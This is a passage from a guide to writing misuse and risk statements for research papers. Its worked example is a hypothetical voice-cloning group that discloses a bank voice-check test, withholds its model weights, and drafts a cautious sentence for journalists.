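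The $14 purchase makes this convincing because it shows what a manipulator could already buy without reading the paper. The claim that defenders will benefit more is plausible but only an opinion. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much extra manipulation the paper might cause or say what would change their minds about the templates.

### A misuse statement for the voice cloner

Suppose the voice-cloning group has now run the bank test from the earlier examples, with the bank's permission. It could write this:

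> A thief with a laptop, a victim's account details and a short voicemail greeting might use our method to pass a bank's telephone voice check. In a test that one bank allowed, clones made from 5 seconds of speech passed in 12 of 40 attempts. Clones from an older system passed in 14 but needed 30 seconds of speech. Our method therefore mainly adds risk for people whose only public recordings are short. We know of no such theft but have not searched bank or police records. If banks keep these checks, we guess there is a 1% to 10% chance of a theft using a 5-second clone within two years. We are publishing the method but withholding the model weights, the recordings and the bank's name. We told the bank and its software supplier three months before publication. We will reconsider these decisions in six months, or sooner if thieves use such clones, another group releases similar weights or banks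 stop relying on voice alone.

The first sentence describes the threat model. It mentions the account details because a cloned voice is useless without them, and a reader who doesn't know this will overestimate the danger. "Might" is the right verb because nobody has seen a thief do it.

The test results are evidence of performance, not of criminal use. "12 of 40" is better than "30%" because it shows how small the test was. With so few attempts, the true rate at this bank could easily be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and the group can't claim that its clones are better or worse than the older ones. A careful reviewer would also ask what counts as an attempt, because if the bank allows three tries and each has an independent 30% chance, a thief would get through about 66% of the time. This belongs in the paper's main text, next to the description of the test.

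The older system is the baseline, and the next sentence identifies who is worse off, which is more useful than calling the improvement large or small.

To keep readers from mistaking "we know of no such theft" for the result of an investigation, the group admits that it hasn't searched any records. It calls its estimate a guess for the same reason. The estimate has a time limit and a condition so that people can later check it fairly, and its range shows how unsure the group is. In the earlier bank example, preparing at once made sense if the chance of misuse was above 2%, which falls inside this range, so the statement doesn't settle whether a bank should do so.

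Withholding the weights fits the threat model, because a thief with no training in machine learning probably couldn't rebuild the system from a description, while other researchers could. If the group were mainly worried about a gang that employs engineers, withholding the weights would achieve much less, and the group should consider withholding part of the method too. Telling the bank and its supplier first gave them a three-month head start, and is the kind of concrete step that Happe and Cito found in few papers.

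The last sentence lists what would change the group's mind. A theft would raise its estimate of the risk. If another group released similar weights, there would be little point in keeping these private, and if banks stopped relying on voice alone, the weights could do much less harm. The six-month date is a reminder to review the decision if none of this happens.

If the group sold voice cloning, it should say so too, because the statement also describes the product favourably. A group that had run no test would have to replace the results with something like "We have not tried this on a bank," and should probably leave out the percentages. It could still describe the threat, give the 30-second baseline and suggest that a bank run the test.

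### One sentence for a journalist

Most people will never see the statement. They will see whatever a journalist takes from it, so the group should prepare a sentence it would be happy to read in a newspaper:

> Five seconds of recorded speech was sometimes enough to fool one bank's voice check, whereas older software needed 30 seconds. We put the chance of a theft by this method within two years at 10% or less, but banks still shouldn't rely on voice alone.

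The baseline stays but the counts are gone, so "sometimes" and "one bank's" have to replace them. The group keeps the likelihood because people judge someone who raised a false alarm less harshly if the warning gave the odds. It quotes the top of its range, which is safer, but the sentence no longer shows that the figure is a guess. The closing advice is for banks because they are the ones who can change the check.

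The order of the clauses also matters, because a journalist in a hurry may stop at the first comma. The words before it are true on their own. The group can't stop an editor from cutting "sometimes", but it can ask to see the headline.
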